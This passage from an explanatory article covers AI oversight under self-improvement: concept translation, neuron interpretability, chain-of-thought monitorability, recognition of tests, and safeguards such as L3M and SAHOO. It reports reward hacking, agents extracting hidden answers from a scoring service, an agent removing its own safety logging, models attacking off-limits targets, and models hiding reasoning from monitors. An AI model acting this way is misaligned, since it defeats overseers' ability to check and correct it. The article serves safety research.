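One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a camera image or a reward signal, which stays the same when the agent's concepts change. De Blanc rejects this approach because the signal only stands in for what people care about and the agent may manipulate it, as in the vault camera example.

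The LessWrong entry *ontological crisis* describes two extreme outcomes: a system might keep pursuing outdated goals, with catastrophic results, or lose its understanding of the world and become harmless. A milder outcome seems more likely for trained networks, because they have no explicit utility function to break and their concepts and habits change together during training. A translated goal might work in nearly every case but fail where the old and new concepts divide the world differently, as in the middle of the corridor, and routine tests could easily miss such failures.

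### How far apart the concepts could get

In October 2026 the safety nonprofit FAR.AI held an event at which a working group tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, concludes that the participants were imagining different outcomes, and sorts these into three levels:

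1. A much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems with ease but stays mostly in the digital world.
2. AI that acts in the physical world by itself, for example by running robot factories, while still reasoning in terms that people can understand.
3. AI that conceives of the world so differently that people cannot follow what it is doing.

At the third level, oversight fails even if the AI cooperates. Conitzer compares such oversight to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can choose between dinner and the park, but that ability doesn't help it answer the question about moving.

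Conitzer does not estimate how likely this level is, and is unsure how anyone could show that the second level would happen and the third would not. He doubts the view, held by some, that human intelligence is universal and that we could understand anything given enough time. An alien with no feel for everyday mechanics might predict the result of every experiment and still never think of the wheel, and people may be in the same position with quantum physics. The distinction between predicting results and seeing how to use them is useful for oversight, because engineers might confirm each prediction an AI makes and still have no idea what plans those predictions make possible.

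Conitzer finds hints of the third level in a story of AI takeover by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), where the AI's thoughts end up "in something of a different language", much as science differs from folk theory. In the story, safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts stop recognising them. This failure requires much less than the third level, since a monitor can fail on unfamiliar concepts that people could learn. The comparison with science also only partly supports the third level, because people did learn science, though slowly.

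The main counterargument is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to much the same concepts, so most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into a strong AI's terms. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. If it fails badly, an AI could not faithfully represent what people's instructions mean, and interpretability would yield only loose correlations. Wentworth gives a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to expect such a failure. He also admits to simplifying, since the more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is so long that developers would need great precision to train it into a system.

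In a reply in the comments, Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim than that AI is "utterly alien". He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts when they are tied to what a system can do, and the least when they depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. He puts human values and willingness to accept correction in this last group, and these are the concepts overseers care about most.

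Another commenter answers that an AI that predicts people well will need to represent their values, because those values affect what people do. This seems right, and it should make the concepts easier to find. But the human simulator also needs an excellent model of what people think in order to fool them.

Evidence is mixed on whether separate learners converge on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues, whose chess study is described below, cite earlier work that found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the game without human examples. But two versions of the orbit network came to represent different physics, though people already had the concepts for both. Subliminal learning usually requires models to share a base, which suggests that models can encode similar abilities in quite different ways. A translation made for one model may therefore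 be of little use for a successor trained from scratch.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them:

1. They chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves.
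2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero selected with weaker lines it had considered, and found a direction in the network's activations that separated them. Each direction was a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed a further 27.1% of the remainder, keeping candidates that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

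Fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would get through. Many of the rest were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the figure does not mean that 97.6% were beyond human understanding. The players did, however, see only concepts that had already passed a teaching test.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages in the study correspond to these scores:

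| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 puzzles to 24. All four improved, although one solved only one more puzzle than before. The before and after puzzles were different, so some of the gain may reflect easier positions or practice. At least one concept, which involved valuing space over material, was not learned. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an earlier puzzle on this concept missed it in a later one.

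In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then brought it back to that square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king weaker, which in one line of play made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. Strong players know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, but they had not thought of combining them here for a slow advantage instead of a quick attack. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. This chess is superhuman, but it is far from Conitzer's third level.

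The players learned the concepts from examples, without anyone putting them into words. That is enough to play better chess, but an engineer who has to justify a decision about an AI to a regulator would need more than examples, and would rarely know the subject as well as a grandmaster knows chess.

### Neurons that people can read

In late 2026, several groups reported that language models are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October that the field had misread its best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers had usually accepted this view and concluded that they must train a second network to separate the concepts. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive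 and negative activations separately, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

For comparison, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Some of the change comes from better tools, and some from recognising how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these were unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how "one job" is defined.

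In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions on another Qwen model. A judge model given only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test. In a harder one, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with a simulation based on the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, so the descriptions capture most, but not all, of what these neurons do.

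In November, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), who examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a book of the Bible, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally concern related ideas. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features that researchers extract with a second network.

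In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Overseers need to be able to find such behaviours when a model changes. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

The number of neurons overseers would have to interpret is a separate issue. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, the largest model would use more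 than 8,000 unexplained neurons for each token. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure itself.

Reading neurons one by one also doesn't show how they work together, so engineers could understand each neuron and still miss what the whole system does. Because AI agents wrote the descriptions and a model judged them, engineers who rely on this method at scale are trusting AI to interpret the neurons correctly.

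### Untranslatable, or not yet translated

These results point to concepts that people have not yet translated, but none of them identifies a concept that people could never grasp. Much that looked unreadable in 2023 became readable within three years, which is a good reason not to treat today's gaps as permanent.

But the evidence would look much the same if a few untranslatable concepts existed, because researchers report the concepts they managed to describe, and the AlphaZero study discarded most candidates before any person saw them. Language models learn from human writing, so we would expect their concepts to resemble ours. AlphaZero did not learn from human writing, but it plays a game whose rules people invented. A line of successors that learned mainly from their own experiments would be less likely to stay close to human concepts, and nobody can test such a system yet. Convincing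 evidence of the third level would have to be far stronger than one missed chess puzzle, such as a concept that reliably improves another network's performance and that experts still cannot learn after long and careful teaching.

Translating an AI's concepts slowly can be almost as bad for oversight as being unable to translate them. Suppose each generation of an AI brings 1,000 important new concepts, and each of 20 experts can translate one a day. If the next generation arrives after four five-day weeks, the experts will have translated 400, and some of those may already be out of date.

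A complete translation would not solve ARC's problem by itself either. In the vault example, a correct translation exists from the start, but training on people's answers may still produce the human simulator. Readable neurons help because engineers can check the reporter's answers against them. If the part of the network that represents camera tampering is active while the reporter reports that all is well, the engineers have reason to stop the plan.

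## Unreadable reasoning and models that recognise tests

Comparing a model's answers with the activity of its neurons is still mostly a research method. In daily work, AI companies rely more on the chain of thought, which is already in words. If the bank's agent intends to skip a fraud check, it may write that down before it acts, and an automatic monitor can block the action or alert an engineer.

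### Why models reason in words

While a transformer works on one token, information can only move up through its layers. To send a result back to the bottom layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it again. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 200 steps that each depend on the one before, the model must write out intermediate results at least three times.

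*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity. Its authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety organisations. On hard tasks a model needs the text as working memory, and it normally uses words in their ordinary senses because it learned language from people. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but later training could easily remove that habit.

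Training also helps if developers base rewards only on the result, because the model then gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look innocent.

Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work was scored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI thinks its monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the monitor was not running on them.

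### What the text leaves out

A model can do short reasoning entirely inside its layers. The reasoning it writes out may then justify an answer it had already reached, or may give it more steps in which to calculate without describing the calculation.

Researchers measure what a model's reasoning omits by planting a hint in the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

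Both models are old, and they hardly needed written reasoning to copy a hint. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found, in experiments that included the small open model Qwen3-8B, that monitoring sometimes failed even when the model could not have reached its answer without the text. A model may need to write down part of its reasoning and still omit the part an overseer is looking for.

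Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring to work:

1. The written reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks.
2. People can read it.
3. It matches the computation that the model performed.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it.
5. It adds something to what the model's actions already show.

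They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published evidence on some of these conditions, but none had covered all five.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The clearest change came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In the company's tests, one model does a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint affected the first model's answer. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

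Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. It wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Much, but not all, of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete with no written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the strongest argument for monitoring, because the model can complete a growing set of tasks without writing out its reasoning.

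OpenAI also measures whether a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. In March 2026, it found that reasoning models struggled with this. In later tests, among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning when told to may never do so to mislead anyone, but overseers can no longer assume that it is unable to.

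According to OpenAI, Astra is also better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. However, OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which had become less informative, so part of the drop could come from misbehaviour it missed. Tests based on actions are better evidence. On a set of very hard security problems, Sol attacked a planted off-limits target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did.

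Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this partly to models' growing ability to work without writing out their reasoning and to control what they do write. Models also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, he writes, and developers have to supervise those messages. The other companies report milder changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as finding Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. They also quote Anthropic as finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning.

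The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models specifically to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already degraded. Nobody has established whether the gains survive further training, which is important for a system that keeps retraining itself.

### Reasoning that stays in numbers

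In latent reasoning, a model's intermediate steps stay as lists of numbers and never become words. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) contrasts the two processes roughly as follows:

$$x\to r_1\to\cdots\to r_m\to a\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\to z_1\to\cdots\to z_L\to a$$

Both start with a question *x* and end with an answer *a*. On the left, each *r* is a token that anyone can read. On the right, each *z* is a list of activations that the model feeds straight back into itself.

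Reasoning in lists of numbers is attractive because a list can carry far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000. The model will not use all of that capacity, but it no longer has to reduce each thought to a single token. However, an overseer who opens the log finds numbers with no built-in translation into words.

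Researchers disagree about how much of this they can recover. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used probes to find meaningful steps in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and improved the models' answers by pushing the numbers in the directions the probes had identified. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier work had taken for reasoning also appear in models that do not reason this way, and even in untrained ones. A pattern alone is therefore poor evidence, and researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes as predicted, as with the Othello network. An overseer would still learn less from a good set of probes than from a page of plain English, because someone has to decide beforehand what to look for.

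A related design, the looped transformer, passes each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output. In a September 2026 Fortune article about Astra's design, Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. The article followed a report that Astra uses looping. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics were less worried about Astra than about competitors copying the idea and taking it further.

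The machine-learning writer Raschka thinks the alarm was overdone. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model, runs its 22 layers twice, so it is about as deep as an ordinary model with 44 layers, and it still writes tokens as usual. Raschka's view seems right for two loops, but running the same 22 layers 32 times would give a depth of 704, and the model could do a great deal of computation between one word and the next. Overseers therefore need to know how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for companies to calculate and report this number.

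According to Davies and Bearman, no leading model is confirmed to use full latent reasoning, and OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses looping. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. If OpenAI is right, written reasoning can become less informative even when companies keep it.

### What models can report about themselves

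Engineers could also ask the model what is going on inside it. The answer is useful only if the model has a self-model that reflects its actual internal states, and is not simply repeating what people write about minds. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with an experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026):

1. Researchers identify a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters.
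2. They tell the model that they may insert a "thought" into its activity.
3. In some trials they add the pattern, and in control trials they add nothing.
4. They ask whether the model notices an inserted thought and, if so, what it is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, more often than other models. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because a model that answered "yes" every time would still have to name the right concept. Opus 4.1 also reported the thought immediately, before its own writing could have revealed the concept. But its description of a thought as "overly intense" may have been made up, since nothing linked the description to the model's internal state.

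A 20% success rate makes a report much more informative than silence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, inserted a thought in half of its trials. If a model detects a fifth of them and never raises a false alarm, its report settles the matter, while its silence only lowers the chance that a thought is present from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5}\approx 44\%$$

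Better self-knowledge could therefore help overseers. An agent that knew a hint had changed its answer could tell them. Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, which found that a model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. They can do this even if they describe the internal calculation badly. Pachocki sees great value in combining ideas from chain-of-thought and activation monitoring, and gives the example of "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct. All of this depends on the model being willing to report what it knows, which is also the problem in ARC's vault example.

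### Recognising a test

A model can recognise that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

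That study measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. Later figures show how often they do so without being asked.

| Model | Tests | Evidence of recognition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage scenarios | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
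| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, same effort setting | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal activity | about 29% |

The Mythos figure comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. The rows from different companies are not comparable, because the tests differ and contrived scenarios are easier to spot than ordinary coding. However, the newer OpenAI model recognised more tests of each kind than the older one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) also concluded that models had become better at telling tests from real use, and that this could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

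Recognition weakens a test even if the model has nothing to hide. The bank's agent might see that a refund request is staged and follow the rules closely, because that is evidently what the exercise is about. With a real customer and a long queue, it might not. Let *w* be the share of test cases that the agent recognises, *r* its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and *u* its rate in the others. The test then measures

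$$m = w\,r+(1-w)\,u$$

while the bank will experience something close to *u*. If the agent breaks the refund rules in 2% of cases that it takes for real, and never in those it recognises, a test in which it recognises half the cases gives 1%. If it recognises nine in ten, the test gives 0.2%, although the agent is exactly the same. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those of a test whose questions the model saw in training. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

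A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it thinks nothing is at stake. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside its assignment. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how far this influenced its actions. Such a belief is dangerous in practice when it is wrong. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

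One remedy is to exclude cases where a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the test recognition that Astra wrote down does not explain its improvement. But Anthropic found that awareness of tests in Claude Mythos 5 was "not always verbalized", and a filter that searches the written reasoning would miss the unwritten cases. As models write less of their reasoning, the measured rate of recognition could fall even as they get better at recognising tests.

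## Technical safeguards for self-improving systems

A model that can tell when it is being tested and does not write out its reasoning could pass a review without being safe. Overseers therefore also need safeguards that work even if they misjudge the model. The most basic safeguard is to prevent the system from changing certain parts of the improvement loop.

### Keeping evaluators, permissions and logs out of reach

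The most important parts are the evaluator that scores each change, the permissions that limit what the system may access, and the logs of its actions. The bank's agent could freely rewrite its payment code while all three are stored on machines it cannot write to. If a rewrite breaks the fraud check, the engineers can still find the fault, block the new version and restore the old one.

Pu and colleagues would also keep final approval of changes and the power to restore earlier versions outside the system's control. They think a system may propose a better safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it. They infer this from cases of tampering, including one in which an agent removed the logging that its own safety detector relied on, and they note that the arrangement still needs testing.

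*RSIGym* (2026) describes a research platform that checks an agent's permissions and budget every time the agent calls a service. Researchers who want the agent to improve only its scaffold can withdraw the training service, so the model stays the same however the agent rewrites its own code. They can also fix individual settings or restrict them to a list of allowed values.

Outside tests have some experimental support. In one study covered in the survey by Pu and co-authors, a system rewrote both its policy and the tests for that policy. Its results on those tests could stay good while its performance on sealed tests got worse. Requiring outside approval reduced these regressions.

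Even an evaluator that the system cannot edit may leak information through its scores. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes research agents that sent predictions to a remote service, which held the correct answers and returned only a score. Some agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work.

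Returning less information may be a better remedy. A score with 10,000 possible values can reveal about 13 bits, while "accepted" or "rejected" reveals at most one. REUSE, a method in the same survey, returns only that decision to the search. This limits what the agents learn about the test, but it also gives them less guidance on how to improve.

### L3M: permissions backed by proofs

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, went further and proved properties of the permission checks themselves. L3M is software from Amazon that runs AI agents. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Permissions work in four steps:

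1. A person writes a grant that lists what an agent may use, such as certain folders and websites.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates a digital token for each permission in the grant and none for anything else.
3. Every operation that touches a file, the network or a model requires the matching token. Code that tries to get round this does not compile.
4. An agent that starts a helper can give it only permissions that lie within its own grant.

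Agents can also write new tools for themselves without gaining new permissions. Each tool must declare which kinds of access it needs, and L3M offers it to the agent only if the agent already holds the tokens for that access.

The proofs show, for example, that no agent can issue a grant to itself and that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders. These results concern L3M's code and do not depend on the model's intentions, so they still hold after the weights change. A refusal rate measured before the change may not hold afterward.

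However, each theorem covers a single check. Eisenach and his co-authors argue informally that the checks work together, and they state that no theorem covers the safety of a whole session. An agent can still do harm within its grant. For example, if the bank lets it send payments, L3M will not stop it from sending a wrong one.

Agents that improve L3M itself could also exploit a loophole. The compiler will reject a change that breaks a theorem but may accept one that weakens the theorem's wording. Eisenach and colleagues therefore require someone other than the optimising agent to hold the specifications and evaluation criteria, under a separate grant. They have not measured any self-improvement under this arrangement.

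They measured how much the restrictions hindered Claude Opus 5 on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Software and tools | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M, with a command line | 41.7% |
| L3M, with only tools that it can undo or that a token limits in advance | 27.0% |
| The same, without tools the agent wrote | 24.3% |

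The gap between the first two rows may reveal little about safety, because nobody had yet tuned L3M for performance. The drop to the next row is more informative. Removing the command line cut successful attempts from 34 to 18. Letting agents write their own tools gained one task out of 37, which could easily be chance.

L3M can also have a second model review risky calls and refer a call to a person only if the two models continue to disagree. A person would have had to decide 2.4% of reviewed calls. This low rate is encouraging for overseers with little time, although it does not show that the models were right when they reached agreement. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85% and made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved.

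L3M saves a file before an agent changes it, so engineers can restore the earlier version, but they cannot recall a message that has already left the computer. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken.

### SAHOO and limits on drift

An agent's behaviour can get worse even when the agent stays within its permissions, so another safeguard is to measure how much the behaviour has changed and stop the process when it changes too much.

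*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines this with two other checks. One tests whether outputs still obey fixed rules, such as writing valid code or not inventing facts. The other estimates the risk that the next cycle will undo earlier gains. The process stops after 20 cycles, or earlier if drift or the estimated risk passes its limit, an output breaks all its rules, or quality stops improving for three cycles.

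The measure of drift is the Goal Drift Index. Written as a weighted sum, it is

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,M+0.29\,D+0.21\,S+0.12\,V$$

where *M* is the change in meaning, *D* the change in the output's statistical distribution, *S* the change in its structure and *V* the change in vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from people's judgements of drift. They then had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work on 63 tasks of each of three kinds.

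| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Mean drift (limit 0.44) | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Rules that a computer can easily check were never broken. Truthfulness tasks improved least and accounted for every violation, more than half of which were fabrications. Average drift on those tasks stayed well below the limit, so the index alone would have given little warning.

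This is a basic weakness of measuring change instead of harm. If the bank's agent altered one digit of an account number, its output would hardly change on any of the four measures, but the money would go to the wrong person. Translating a whole report into French would register as a large change but might harm nobody.

The results are also less reliable than the table suggests. The paper reports that both 27.5% and 91.5% of tasks converged, though its count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure. It also gives two sizes for the set of tasks used to choose the limits. The cycles appear to revise the model's answers without changing its weights, so SAHOO is a useful example of the method but hardly a test of it across generations.

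### Testing again and again

Repeating a test creates a statistical problem. Suppose a test wrongly approves one bad version in twenty, and an improvement loop proposes fifty bad versions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

One solution is to divide a fixed allowance for error among the tests. The engineers could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongful approval in the first test and 1.25% in the second, halving it each time. The total then never exceeds 5%, however many tests they run. SGM, another method in the survey by Pu and colleagues, uses an allowance of this kind. However, later versions need far stronger evidence, because the permitted error in this example falls to about 0.005% by the tenth test.

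Safety tests also depend on which earlier model each new version is compared with. If each version may score up to two points lower on safety than its parent, the score can fall twenty points over ten versions without any version failing. Comparing every version with the same early model prevents this, provided that the early model was acceptably safe.

### A fresh safety case for each generation

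A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the evidence for each claim and the assumptions behind it. For the bank's agent, one claim might be that it cannot send more than £10,000 without a person's approval. The evidence would include tests of the payment limit, and one assumption would be that the agent cannot split a large payment into small ones. If the agent writes itself a tool for making payments in batches, the limit still works but the assumption may no longer hold.

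Each new generation needs its own safety case, but engineers can reuse any claim whose evidence and assumptions do not depend on what changed. Claims about permissions set outside the agent may still hold after its weights change, but claims about its honesty or refusals need new evidence because training can alter behaviour unintentionally. Engineers therefore have less to redo when more of the safety case rests on external controls.

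If new versions arrive faster than engineers can renew the safety case, the only safe choices are to delay deployment or assess changes in batches. Who should judge safety cases and whether the law should require them are governance questions.

The research so far supports only parts of such an argument. Pu and his co-authors examined six systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure. They found much more direct evidence for gains in capability than for the systems keeping to their constraints and staying correctable over time.

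### Explicit world models

A more ambitious proposal is to build AI around a model of the world that people can inspect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks, ideally by proof, that the system's actions satisfy the specification according to the world model.

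This design could also cover successors, because the verifier checks each proposed action whatever system proposed it. It need not confront the Löbian obstacle directly, since the agent does not have to prove that its own reasoning or its successor's is sound. L3M is a small example of the same idea, with file paths and permissions as its "world". Extending the idea to things like customers, markets and fraud is the difficult part.

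A simple bound shows why. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most ε whenever the world model is adequate, then

$$P(\text{harm})\le \varepsilon+P(\text{world model is inadequate})$$

A proof might reduce ε to one in a million, but if there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the bound is still just over 1%. A better proof would hardly change that. The specification adds a further risk because it may not forbid something people would consider harmful.

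Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, developed a related design called Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would have no goals to pursue in the world. It would form explanations of data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

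For a proposed action *a*, the guardrail would average over its possible explanations *h* of the data:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a)=\sum_h P(h\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid h,a)$$

Suppose the bank blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. Under the most likely explanation of a customer's behaviour, which has a weight of 0.9, a transfer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Under a less likely one, with a weight of 0.1, the chance is 30%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so the guardrail blocks the transfer. A system that used only the most likely explanation would have allowed it.

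Scientist AI would treat what people write as data to explain, not as correct answers to copy. This is a direct response to the problem of ARC's human simulator, a reporter that predicts what people believe instead of what is true. It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce this behaviour. The guardrail must also improve as the agent does, because a harmful plan will look safe if none of the guardrail's explanations covers how the plan works. People can also turn a system without goals into part of an agent by repeatedly carrying out its recommendations.

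Progress since these proposals has mostly been groundwork. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded the Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as director, to develop tools for world models, specifications and proofs. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could also be extracted from capable agents.

### AI researchers on a measurable problem

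If AI speeds up research on making AI more capable, it might also speed up research on making AI safe. The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues tested this on the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model trains on those imperfect labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if it had trained on correct labels. People who supervise an AI more capable than themselves would face a similar problem.

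The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

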